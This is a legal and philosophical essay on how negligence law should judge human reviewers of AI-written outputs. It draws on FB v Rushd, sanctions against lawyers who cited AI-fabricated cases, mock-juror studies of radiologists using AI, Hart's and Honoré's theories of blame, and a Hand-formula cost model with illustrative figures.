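The trial judge considered the examination and the conversation with the parents separately. He decided that the girl had probably been unusually quiet when Dr Rushd examined her, but that the signs were subtle. One expert had said that spotting them "often needs a senior pair of eyeballs", and the judge concluded that missing them was not negligent for someone in Dr Rushd's post. He also excused how Dr Rushd handled the conversation. An experienced doctor would probably have remarked that the child looked fine and asked how she had been different earlier, but the judge thought this was too much to expect of a senior house officer.

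The appeal judges disagreed with him about the conversation. Medical schools teach students very early to take a patient's history, and Lady Justice Thirlwall called the question Dr Rushd had not asked "entirely obvious". No witness had suggested that only a consultant would think to ask it. Dr Rushd had also believed, wrongly, that parents always volunteer anything frightening they have seen. The court found her negligent on this point and did not need to reconsider the examination.

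The same doctor could therefore be blameless for missing a subtle sign and negligent for not asking a simple question. Reviewing AI outputs often involves both kinds of task. A newly qualified doctor might not recognise that a treatment plan is slightly wrong for an unusual form of epilepsy, but she can be expected to check that the letter is about the patient in front of her. A reviewer who assumes that the software would have flagged anything important makes a mistake similar to the one Dr Rushd made about parents.

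Lord Justice Jackson added a short judgment on the principle. Some earlier courts had considered a doctor's own experience, and in 1959 one made allowance for a surgeon who was "a comparative beginner". *Wilsher* replaced that approach in claims like this one. Dr Rushd had to meet the standard of a reasonably competent senior house officer in an emergency department. Neither her youth and inexperience nor her six months in a children's department changed that standard.

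Jackson acknowledged that it is harsh to hold people liable for failing to do what they could not do. He called the resulting standard "an imperfect compromise" between the interests of society and fairness to the practitioner. If a doctor lacks the skill her post requires, the health trust that put her there has to pay. Jackson ended by noting the pressure on junior doctors, especially at night. He said that even good ones sometimes fall short, so he plainly did not think a finding of negligence made someone a bad doctor.

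### Does experience ever raise the standard?

In a commentary on *FB*, the barristers Petts and Cunningham suggest that a doctor who moves between departments is effectively judged without regard to earlier experience. The point in *FB* about Dr Rushd's time in paediatrics may be narrower. Berz notes that English courts do hold people to relevant knowledge they have beyond the ordinary. These views can be compatible if a court distinguishes general experience from knowledge of a particular danger. A reviewer's years in a specialist clinic might not raise the standard expected of her, but if she knows that the AI tool often drops the word "null", she can hardly ignore that just because most of her colleagues don't know it.

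A contract may also affect the standard. A patient in a public emergency department does not choose the doctor, but a client may hire a solicitor because of her record. Jackson quoted a 1972 judgment in which Mr Justice Megarry thought that such a client could expect skill to match the solicitor's experience. Later cases conflict, and Jackson left the question open. Someone who hires a renowned specialist to check an AI-written contract could therefore argue that they had paid for more than ordinary competence. The argument would be weaker for a client who paid for a firm's standard service and never learned who did the checking.

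### Post or task?

The judges in *FB* agreed, but they described the standard slightly differently. Jackson referred mostly to the post. Thirlwall referred to the task, and said that a registrar who performs surgery must be as competent as a consultant performing it. *Healthcare Professional Standards in Pandemic Conditions* also reads the cases as about the act rather than the person who does it.

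Whether a court looks at the post or the task usually makes no difference, because hospitals give harder tasks to people in more senior posts. It could matter for the two doctors who approved the faulty letters. If the court looks at the post, it might expect the neurologist to understand the description of the scan, but expect the junior doctor only to notice that she did not understand it and ask for help. If it looks at the task, it might require anyone who gives final approval to a neurology letter to be able to read what the letter relies on. Both doctors would then have to meet the same standard.

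When a reviewer gives the final approval, it seems better to set the standard of care by the task than by the reviewer's post. The patient's risk is the same whoever approves the letter, and a clinic should not be able to lower the standard by giving the job to someone on a lower grade. Setting the standard by the post makes more sense when a junior reviewer does a first check and someone senior does a second. The junior reviewer's task is then to catch the obvious errors and pass on the doubtful ones, so expecting a consultant's knowledge from her would make the second check pointless.

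Jackson said that judging people by their posts works in hospitals because of their clear hierarchy, from consultants through registrars to junior doctors. Many companies that employ people to check AI outputs have no such hierarchy. "AI quality reviewer" might describe a retired surgeon or a student on a short contract, so a court could learn little from the title. It would probably have to ask which decisions the company had given the person.

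### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have dealt with many lawyers who cited cases made up by AI, and inexperience has tended to affect the penalty more than the finding of fault. In *Ayinde*, Mr Justice Ritchie first had to decide who should pay the costs wasted by the fake cases. He could not establish whether the pupil barrister had used AI, but he found her conduct improper, unreasonable and negligent, and ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Her inexperience counted later, when other High Court judges considered contempt proceedings against her. They also raised questions about the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work.

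In the Upper Tribunal's 2026 immigration case, the junior caseworker's inexperience did not excuse the senior solicitor either, but was a reason for him to check more carefully.

American courts have punished lawyers who only signed a filing that someone else drafted. In *Wadsworth v Walmart* (2025), a federal court in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The lawyer who had drafted it with his firm's AI tool was fined $3,000 and lost permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues who had signed it without reading it were fined $1,000 each. Under the federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, and courts apply an objective test to decide whether she has.

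These rulings all concern an easy check, so we can learn little from them about ability. A better test would be a real case that an AI tool had subtly misdescribed. A pupil might read the whole judgment and still miss an error that a specialist would recognise at once. By analogy with *Wilsher*, a court should ask what a competent barrister doing that work would have noticed, and whether the pupil had asked her supervisor about anything she found difficult.

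### Understanding, overseeing and using AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement on AI harms applies the ordinary law of professional negligence to people who use AI. The statement does not bind judges, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes, but it may well influence them. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the Taskforce says English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

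The statement says that professionals should understand the tools they use. A lawyer should be able to explain to a client, at least in broad terms, how the AI works. Clyde & Co adds that a clinician who does not understand a tool well enough will struggle to show that she could have used it with reasonable care. This is a problem for junior staff whose employer chooses the software and gives them half an hour of training, because they may not understand when it tends to fail and may have no way to find out. The firm advises healthcare providers to train users before deploying a tool.

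Professionals must also oversee what the AI produces. According to the statement, quoted by Legal Futures, someone who fails to do so "is likely to be found negligent". Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes a range of such failures. A lawyer might give a client an AI output without reading it, or she might read it carefully but fail to identify and deal with the risk of errors or bias in the system. Whom she is compared with matters much more in the second case, because avoiding that failure may require some statistical knowledge that many good lawyers lack, while avoiding the first takes no special ability.

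A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Mills & Reeve list the statement's examples, which include an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud across a very large number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who does not suggest an AI tool to a client with masses of documents to review. Another is a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and was available at a reasonable cost. This example fits a radiologist with her own practice better than one employed by a hospital, who usually cannot buy the system herself.

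The statement says a court will judge a failure to use AI by asking what a reasonable professional "of a comparable rank/specialism" would have done. The word "rank" is close to Jackson's emphasis on the post. A court might expect a law firm partner to suggest a document-review tool without expecting the same of a trainee. On this wording, two trainees of the same rank would face the same standard, even if one was in her first month and the other was about to qualify.

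Good records could decide some of these cases. Mandagere explains that when a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, a court may treat the claimant's evidence more favourably and the defendant's more critically. The Taskforce suggests that this could apply where a professional should have recorded why she thought an output was reliable but did not. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to record their prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such a record would also help a court tell whether a reviewer had failed to look at something or had looked and misunderstood it.

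### Declining to follow a better machine

Berz asks whether a doctor is negligent if she disagrees with an AI system that is more accurate than the average doctor. Berz thinks that accuracy alone cannot create a duty to follow the system. For that duty to arise, the system must also have regulatory approval and suit the patient, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service, must have endorsed it as part of responsible practice. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made its recommendation. Even then, she may disagree, but she should be able to explain why. Evidence that the system works badly for patients like hers would be a good reason, but general unease would not.

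These conditions would protect doctors from having to obey a system that nobody has properly tested. The requirement to understand the recommendation is more debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs work. If equally good trials showed that an AI system found more cancers than doctors did, a patient whose cancer it had found might reasonably ask why her doctor was entitled to ignore the finding because it came without an explanation. Berz replies that AI testing does not yet give doctors the assurance that drug trials do, which is a reason for better testing as much as for better explanations.

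Berz also argues that doctors vary, so a system that is better than the average doctor may not be better than a particular one. She thinks a claimant who says a doctor should have deferred to the AI would have to prove that its advantage was decisive for that doctor and that patient. This brings individual ability back into the standard, although Berz also says that an objective standard saves courts from adjusting the duty to each defendant's experience. In *FB*, the Court of Appeal refused to make that adjustment in either direction.

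A court could reconcile these positions by treating a doctor's track record as part of what she knew when she made the decision. A radiologist with good evidence that she finds more tumours than the AI has reason to trust her own reading. A novice who knows she is much worse than the AI has reason to follow it or ask a colleague. Both would owe the care of a reasonable radiologist, but a reasonable radiologist would act differently in each position. The argument therefore protects skilled doctors much more than weak ones.

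### What mock jurors think

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment from March 2020, tested how jurors might judge doctors who receive advice from AI. A nationally representative sample of 2,000 people considered a scenario in which an AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose to a doctor treating ovarian cancer. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and whether the doctor accepted the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar advantage.

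A later experiment, which Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, is closer to the work of a reviewer. According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers divided them into five groups and varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had made the same mistake. When the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality, 72.9 per cent of participants found against the radiologist. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

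The radiologist missed the same thing in each version, so participants were not reacting only to the injury. They may have seen the AI's flag as a warning, like the neighbours' advice about the haystack in *Vaughan v Menlove*. But a warning means less if it is often wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were less severe when the researchers told them the AI's error rates. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want to show the jury how often the system raised false alarms, because jurors would otherwise know only about the one flag that was right.

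The same group then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain scan. The AI flagged a bleed, but the radiologist concluded that there was none. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

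In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he first read it on his own and then looked again with the AI's result. The mistake and the injury were the same in both. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when he read it twice.

One explanation is that jurors give credit for effort. If so, they are applying something closer to an individual standard than the law officially allows, because the test under an objective standard is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. But an objective standard could also require a second reading as a precaution, and jurors might think that anything a radiologist missed twice must have been hard to see. Varying the radiologist's experience would have tested more directly whether jurors make allowances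 for beginners, but the experiments did not do this.

Reading a short description also differs from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses. In many countries jurors would not decide the matter, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that some legal systems rely on court-appointed experts. In England a judge would decide, after hearing from radiologists about normal practice. If a responsible body of radiologists read scans only once, with the AI's result already on the screen, *Bolam* would protect a colleague who did the same unless the judge found the practice illogical. Reading the scan twice would help the radiologist most if her profession already expected it, and by then a single reading might be negligent.

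## Is it fair to blame a reviewer who could not have done better?

Under the rule in *Wilsher* and *FB*, a court can find a doctor negligent for missing something she was unable to see. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought this was unfair when it led to criminal punishment. But his essay "Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility" (1961) argued that the state may sometimes punish people for harm they had not foreseen, which some lawyers denied. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, discusses Hart's example of someone who breaks a vase and pleads, "I just didn't think." People usually reply, "But you should have thought", which seems fair because most people are able to think before they act.

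The reply is unfair to someone who lacked that ability, so Hart wanted courts to ask two questions and punish the defendant only if the answer to both is yes. Did the defendant fail to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken? Could he have taken them, given his own capacities? Under an objective standard, the court asks only the first question.

Trying is not always an excuse under the second question. Hart would excuse a man whose history shows that his memory is defective, or who cannot tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one, but not a man who forgot something he could have remembered. The neurologist who approved the faulty letters could have noticed the contradiction, and the junior doctor who also approved them could have asked for help.

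A harder case is a reviewer who has no reason to ask. Suppose a clinic sends its AI-written letters to a freelance reviewer with some nursing training. She cannot choose which letters she gets, and the clinic pays her a fixed fee per letter. One letter tells a patient to take a common antibiotic, which reacts dangerously with an unusual medicine he already takes. The letter names both drugs, but she has never heard of the reaction and nothing looks odd to her. She reads the letter carefully and approves it, and the patient ends up in intensive care. Hart would not punish her, even if a competent reviewer of such letters would have caught the error.

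Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, says that a person can do something if she generally succeeds when she tries, just as someone who can jump a six-foot ditch may still fall in once. This is more useful than asking whether a reviewer could have caught an error with everything else the same, including what she was paying attention to at that second, because in that sense perhaps nobody could ever have done better. On Honoré's view, a reviewer's results on seeded errors are good evidence of whether she could have caught the error she missed, provided the seeded errors are of the same kind. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of seeded errors overall might catch every misspelt name and no drug interactions.

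### Fires and foresight

English criminal courts have judged people of limited ability in more than one way, often in cases about fires. In 1979 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man with schizophrenia for recklessly damaging property. He had crept into a haystack to sleep and lit a fire there to keep warm. The court held that the jury had to consider whether he himself had seen the risk. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* quotes one of the judges, who thought it would be strange if "reckless" were harsher on an accused person than on a defendant in tort. Only compensation was at stake in *Vaughan v Menlove*, the earlier haystack case.

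Two years later, in *Caldwell*, a case about a drunk man who set fire to the hotel where he worked, the House of Lords changed the test. A person could now be reckless without noticing a risk, if it would have been obvious to a reasonable person who thought about it. This stopped drunkenness from being an excuse, but it also caught people who could not have seen the risk even when sober. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a fourteen-year-old girl of low intelligence poured white spirit on the floor of a shed and lit it, destroying the shed. The magistrates acquitted her because she would not have realised the danger even if she had thought about it. The High Court held that this was irrelevant because a reasonable adult would have realised the danger. A year later, in *Regina v Stephen Malcolm R*, the Court of Appeal was uneasy about ignoring a boy's age but followed *Elliott*, adding that other boys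 of his age would have seen the danger anyway.

The House of Lords abandoned this approach to criminal damage in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged eleven and twelve, had set fire to newspapers in the yard behind a shop, and the fire spread and caused serious damage. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, they expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, and everyone accepted that neither had realised the fire might spread. The Lords held that a person is reckless about damage only if he is aware of a risk and taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about.

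*R v G* supports Hart's complaint about cases like *Elliott* but does not adopt his solution. The Lords asked whether the boys had realised the danger, so their test would also acquit an intelligent adult who never thought about the fire. Hart was willing to punish that adult, because he would have asked whether the person could have realised the danger. These cases are also about recklessness, a more serious fault than negligence. English courts still convict people of manslaughter for gross negligence without proof that they foresaw a death. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two hospital doctors who had failed to recognise how ill a patient was after a knee operation.

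Civil courts have kept the objective standard even for people who are very ill. 12KBW's *Dunnage v (1) Randall (2) UK Insurance Limited* describes how an agitated and incoherent man poured petrol over himself at his nephew's home. The nephew was severely burned trying to take a lighter from him. The Court of Appeal held in 2015 that the uncle had been negligent despite his severe mental illness. This seems easier to accept than the result in *Elliott*, because the court was deciding who should pay for the nephew's burns and did not have to condemn his uncle.

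### Is ability enough for blame?

The criminal lawyer Andrew Simester objects that Hart explained only when people are not to blame. Someone who could not have done better is blameless, but it does not follow that everyone who could have done better deserves blame. Greenberg supports this objection with a 1971 manslaughter case from Washington state. Two Native American parents thought their baby had toothache and did not take him to a doctor, partly because they feared that the authorities would take him away. The tooth was infected, and he died. The parents had recognised illness in him before, so they could probably have recognised it this time. Greenberg thinks that wishful thinking misled them, and that their mistake was tragic but did not deserve punishment.

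Greenberg would therefore blame people for a failure only if they were able to avoid it and it also showed ill will or too little concern for others. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks the second condition is unnecessary. For her, it is enough that someone did not take an elementary precaution that they should and could have taken.

Their disagreement matters for lapses of attention, like that of the health service worker who corrected a false record of diabetes and then saved the wrong version. The worker was able to get it right and cared enough to correct the record, so Greenberg's view seems better here. It is harder to excuse a reviewer who knows she makes such slips every afternoon and does nothing about it, but her inaction may itself show too little concern. Pay can also encourage wishful thinking, since a reviewer who loses money whenever she queries a letter has a reason to hope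 that nothing is wrong with it.

Hart's test requires only that a person have normal capacities and a fair opportunity to use them, not complete control. It therefore avoids a further objection, that if we should not blame people for abilities they did not choose, we should not blame them for laziness either, since nobody chooses their temperament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that if we could judge people only for what they control, we might be unable to judge anyone for anything.

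### Taking the rough with the smooth

Honoré thought that people can be responsible even when they are not to blame. In his view, to act is to bet on how things will turn out, and because we take credit when the bet succeeds, even if luck helped, we cannot disown it when it fails. More exactly, he held that someone who controls a situation from which she may gain can keep the gain but must also bear the risk of a corresponding loss.

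This seems hard on people who lose most of their bets. Honoré replied that they benefit too, because other people are responsible for how they treat them. He also thought that even people who often fail would rather be responsible for their actions than be "objects to which things happen". This is a fair point about respect, since a junior doctor may not want to hear that nobody expected better of her.

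But Honoré's kind of responsibility may require no more than an apology and some help, as when one person unavoidably trips another. He thought blame should decrease when a person's capacity is impaired or her choices are very limited. He said that punishing such people in full is like adding weight to the horse that already carries the most. He and Hart therefore largely agree about when to reduce blame.

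Honoré's principle gives little reason to make the freelance reviewer pay for the patient's injury. She did not choose the letter, and she earned the same small fee whether it was easy or dangerous. If taking a fee for work she was not competent to do counts as a gain, she could return the fee. The clinic decided who would check its letters and saved money by not using a doctor, so it should bear most of the risk. The principle gives more reason to make her pay if she skims letters to get through more of them, because she is then putting patients at risk for her own gain.

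### Whose weakness sets the terms?

The legal theorists Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein defend the objective standard on grounds of equality, and Gregory Keating on grounds of fairness. The argument from equality is that an individual standard would let one person decide how safe others are. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, gives the example of a driver who desperately wants to reach the beach early. If her own feelings set the standard, she could drive ten miles an hour faster than everyone else and expose them to more danger. Likewise, if a farmer's incompetence lowered the standard for his haystacks, his neighbours would have to take extra precautions.

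The driver could easily slow down, so her case is simpler than that of someone who cannot do better. But the argument applies to both, because a patient should not get less protection when the least able reviewer happens to open his letter.

However, the clinic, not the freelance reviewer, decided how much skill, time and pay to devote to each letter, and both she and the patient had to accept its decision. The equality argument is therefore a good reason to hold the clinic to a fixed standard, because otherwise it could make patients less safe by hiring cheaper reviewers. But the argument gives the clinic no reason to complain about her, since she did not impose her weakness on the clinic.

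Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, argues that courts expect a fixed amount of care from defendants but usually judge victims by their own capacities. The Restatement makes the same allowance for physical disability in defendants and victims, but Dorfman could not find a case in which a court had lowered the standard for a disabled person who injured someone else. In the cases that the leading textbooks cite, dozens of victims were blind, deaf, lame or old. Only three cases involved a disabled defendant, and the court made no allowance in any of them. In one, a 1937 Maryland case, the court said that short drivers had to be more watchful if their height made it harder to see the road.

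Dorfman thinks this difference is fair because the victim may be killed or injured, while the defendant loses only some freedom to act as he likes. Treating them as equals therefore means making allowances for the victim's weaknesses but not for the defendant's. The Jotwell review calls the idea of respecting people as they are too broad, since nobody has to respect the shortcomings of someone too lazy to learn a dangerous job properly. It argues for a narrower principle of helping people with serious impairments to take part in ordinary life.

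If the patient who received the antibiotic letter has a learning disability, Dorfman's account would protect him from the argument that he should have questioned the prescription. It would also prevent the reviewer from using her lack of training as a defence. But she had little freedom, because she was checking whatever letter came next. The freedom at stake is mostly the clinic's, to run its business cheaply. Dorfman's argument is also about injured people, so it does not support a clinic that wants the reviewer to repay the compensation.

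### Taking on a task that is too hard

A person who could not have done better at a task may still be to blame for taking it on. Goudkamp (2004), in *The Spurious Relationship Between Moral Blameworthiness and Liability for Negligence*, calls this prior fault and gives the example of a driver who has an epileptic fit and crashes. The driver cannot control the car during the fit, but he is to blame for his earlier failure if he had enough warning to stop and did not, or if he failed to take medicine that would have prevented the fit.

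A freelancer who claims to be a pharmacist to get better-paid letters is at fault in the same way, even if she then does her best with every letter. Goudkamp thinks we usually forgive beginners, even those who know they are not yet competent, because they need room to learn. He would not forgive a beginner who starts without proper teaching, does not call in an expert when one is obviously needed, or claims experience she lacks.

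These limits suit people who can choose what they take on. Honoré would place less blame on a reviewer who has to decide on whatever letters the clinic assigns her. She would still have some responsibility if she knew that a letter was beyond her ability and approved it without telling anyone, because she could easily have written a short note about her doubts.

The freelance reviewer did not know that the letter was beyond her ability. As Goudkamp says, people who cannot meet the objective standard often do not realise it, and prior fault does not apply to them. English courts excuse some defendants for this reason. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he did not know about had impaired his brain. The Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent. Dorfman explains that courts excuse an unforeseeable seizure because the driver had no chance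 to prevent the harm, for instance by taking a taxi.

The reviewer had no such chance either, since she could not ask about a reaction she had never heard of. Courts would probably still treat her differently from the lorry driver, because they excuse hidden illness, which is easier to prove, but not a lack of skill. In terms of moral blame, though, the two cases seem much the same.

Her position changes if she learns where her limits are. Suppose the clinic tests her by planting ten dangerous drug interactions in the letters she reviews, and she misses nine. If the clinic tells her this and lets her pass such letters to a pharmacist, she will be at fault for continuing to approve them alone. She will also be at fault if she refuses to look at her results. But if the clinic keeps the results to itself, only the clinic knows that the work is beyond her, and it is to blame for continuing to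 send it to her.

### Blame, compensation and removal

After the patient is injured, people may have to decide who should pay for the harm, whether to blame the reviewer, and whether she should keep checking letters. These decisions need not depend on the same standard.

We should judge blame by the individual prudent-person standard. A standard of honest best effort would be too lenient, because it would excuse a reviewer who ignored a clear sign that she needed help. The freelance reviewer had no such sign, so blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for the failure of a system she barely controls.

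Compensation calls for an objective standard. Even Greenberg, who argues that people should be blamed only for failures that reflect badly on them, does not extend this condition to paying damages. Simons argues in *Negligence* that someone who does her best may still create an unjustified risk.

According to Dorfman, the legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi worried that an objective standard excludes disabled people from ordinary activities, so he wanted to judge people who create risks by their own capacities and compensate victims from public funds. That would be fair to both sides, but without such a fund an individual standard would leave many patients with nothing. Courts can go some way towards Calabresi's aim when they divide responsibility. The Jotwell review notes that American courts increasingly set the standard of care objectively but consider personal shortcomings when they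 compare the parties' fault. A court that took this approach to the clinic and the reviewer could compensate the patient in full and assign the reviewer only a small share of the responsibility.

A reviewer can be removed from the role without being at fault. A driver whose eyesight fails has to stop driving, however careful he is, and a reviewer who cannot catch dangerous errors should stop checking for them. The pass mark should be the same for everyone doing the task, because it is meant to protect the people who rely on the checking. Suppose the clinic requires reviewers to catch 80 per cent of dangerous errors. A conscientious beginner who catches 60 per cent should move to easier letters or get more training, but nobody should call her careless. A gifted neurologist who skims and still catches 90 per cent can keep the job, but she deserves criticism. Goudkamp makes the same point about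 a brilliant surgeon who is content to be merely adequate. The law may not hold him liable, but his patients could reasonably resent his lack of effort.

The clinic should also be slow to remove a reviewer over a single error. Even a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of faulty letters misses some, and luck largely determines whether those contain a misspelt street name or a dangerous prescription.

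## Which standard prevents the most harm for its cost?

A clinic could catch nearly every error in its AI-written letters by having three specialists spend an hour on each one, but few patients would want to pay for that. Economists who study negligence look for the standard that minimises the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. Applying this to reviewers requires working out how much checking is worth its cost, and whether that amount depends on who does the checking.

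### The Hand formula

The test that economists use comes from the American judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbour. Shortly afterwards, six barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left the evening before. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

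Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand did not put numbers on any of these. He said the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he required someone on board only during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

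Economists use the marginal form of the formula, which compares the cost of each extra step of care with the expected loss it prevents. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example of an accident that would cost 100. With no care, its probability is 15 per cent. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the probability to 10 per cent, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8 per cent. People should stop at moderate care, because the step from moderate to high care costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of only 2. Comparing high care only with no care would miss this, because high care costs 6 and prevents an expected loss of 7.

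Judges and juries rarely do this calculation. According to *Misalignments in Tort Law*, the model jury instructions in most American states do not contain the formula, although courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the risk in some way. The formula also does not specify whose burden counts. B could be the burden on an ordinary reviewer, which gives an objective standard, or the burden on the particular reviewer, which gives an individual standard in the prudent-person sense.

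### Five reviewers

The figures in this example are invented. An AI output has a 2 per cent chance of containing an error that would cost someone $5,000, so the expected loss from using it unchecked is $100. Review costs $1 a minute. If there is an error, a reviewer's chance of catching it within t minutes is 1 − exp(−kt), where k measures her ability. Each minute of checking therefore catches the same share of the remaining errors, about 39 per cent if k is 0.5 and about 5 per cent if k is 0.05.

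The total cost of a review is the reviewer's time plus the expected loss from errors she misses, or t + 100 exp(−kt). One more minute costs $1 and reduces the expected loss by about 100k exp(−kt). She should stop when that benefit falls to $1, at t* = ln(100k)/k.

| Reviewer | k | Best time (minutes) | Errors caught in that time | Total cost at best time | Total cost if everyone spends 15 minutes | Total cost if everyone catches 95% |
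|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 7.8 | 98% | $9.82 | $15.06 | $10.99 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 15.0 | 95% | $19.98 | $19.98 | $19.98 |
| Chloe | 0.05 | 32.2 | 80% | $52.19 | $62.24 | $64.91 |
| Dev | 0.02 | 34.7 | 50% | $84.66 | $89.08 | $154.79 |
| Ed | 0.01 | 0 | 0% | $100.00 | $101.07 | $304.57 |

Ana's eighth minute prevents $1.19 of expected loss and her ninth only 72 cents, so she should stop after about eight. Chloe should continue for 32 minutes. Ed's first minute prevents slightly less than a dollar of loss, so he should not start.

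As ability falls, the best review time therefore rises at first and then falls. A weaker reviewer has reason to continue because more errors remain at any given moment, but also has reason to stop because he or she finds a smaller share of them each minute. The best time peaks at about 37 minutes, for a reviewer slightly better than Dev. The share of errors that a reviewer should catch falls steadily as ability falls. For example, Chloe should work four times as long as Ana but will still miss ten times as many errors.

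These results depend on the stakes. If the error would cost $50,000, even Ed should review the output and spend nearly four hours on it.

The illustration also assumes that reviewers differ only in speed, so that anyone with enough time would find every error. More time would not have helped the junior doctor who could not read the description of a scan. Suppose Chloe can never recognise 30 per cent of the errors. She should then stop after 25 minutes instead of 32, and the total cost rises to about $75. She could not catch 95 per cent of the errors however hard she tried.

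### One rule for everyone

Ben's best review takes fifteen minutes and catches 95 per cent of errors. A clinic setting one rule for everyone based on an average reviewer like Ben could require reviewers either to spend fifteen minutes or to catch 95 per cent of errors. Both rules suit Ben perfectly, but they affect other reviewers differently.

Under the fifteen-minute rule, Ana wastes seven minutes on each output, Chloe stops when she would still miss 47 per cent of errors, and the total cost is $10 higher than necessary. The rule is also easy to evade. Shavell points out that negligence law gives people a reason to improve only the parts of their care that courts can check, and he doubts that a court could tell how often a driver looks in the mirror. Similarly, a computer log can record that a reviewer had a letter open for fifteen minutes, but not whether she read it.

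Under the 95 per cent rule, Ana could stop after six minutes, although two more would be worthwhile. Chloe would have to work for an hour. Dev would need two and a half hours, which costs more than using the output unchecked. The Oxford law professor Sandy Steel points out in *Reasonable You* that clumsy people likewise already have to take more precautions than others to bring their risk down to an ordinary level.

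However, Chloe might not follow the rule if the only penalty is paying for the harm. Catching 95 per cent of errors would cost her about $60 in time, but if she works for 32 minutes and compensates everyone harmed by the errors she misses, she spends only $52.19. Thirty-two minutes is also the best amount of care for someone of her ability. The 95 per cent rule would then waste money only on Ana's outputs, at $1.17 each, because Ana has no reason to keep reviewing once she has met the standard.

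Miceli (2006) shows in *On Negligence Rules and Self-Selection* that this pattern is general. Under a single standard, the most able people take too little care, people slightly below average take more care than they should to avoid liability, and people well below average violate the standard and pay damages. He also shows that a court could get everyone to choose their own best level of care by basing the standard on the most able person, provided everyone else finds it cheaper to violate the standard than to meet it.

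In the illustration, that would mean requiring everyone to catch 98 per cent of errors, as Ana should. Ben would need 19.6 minutes to do so. Working for fifteen minutes and paying for every error he missed would cost him $19.98, so he would do the extra work even though it is not worthwhile. Miceli's solution is to make liability increase gradually as care falls further below the standard. If Ben had to pay only for the missed errors that a 98 per cent reviewer would have caught, working for fifteen minutes would cost him $17.98, so he would do that instead.

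Miceli thinks that the rules on causation already work roughly like this. If a speeding train hits a car that has stalled on the crossing, the railway should not have to pay for damage that the train would have done at the speed limit. This separation is harder to make for a reviewer. Out of 100 faulty outputs, Chloe misses 20, and someone who met the 95 per cent standard would have missed five, but there may be no way to tell which five. Each of the 20 victims can say that a proper review would probably have caught the error, so a court might compensate all of them in full. If Chloe had missed only six, none of the victims could show this from the numbers alone, and she might pay nothing. Liability would then jump instead of rising gradually with the number of missed errors, unless there was other evidence, such as how obvious each error was.

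Falling short of the standard and paying damages is also acceptable only as far as compensation goes. A medical regulator would not let a doctor ignore the standard just because she could afford the damages. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer or her employer pays. A freelancer who cannot pay $5,000 has less reason to look for the errors.

### The case for personal standards

Ben-Shahar and Porat want courts to set a separate standard of care for each person. Each person would owe the care that is worthwhile given how burdensome it is for her and how much danger she creates, so trying her best would not always excuse her. This is an individual standard in the prudent-person sense.

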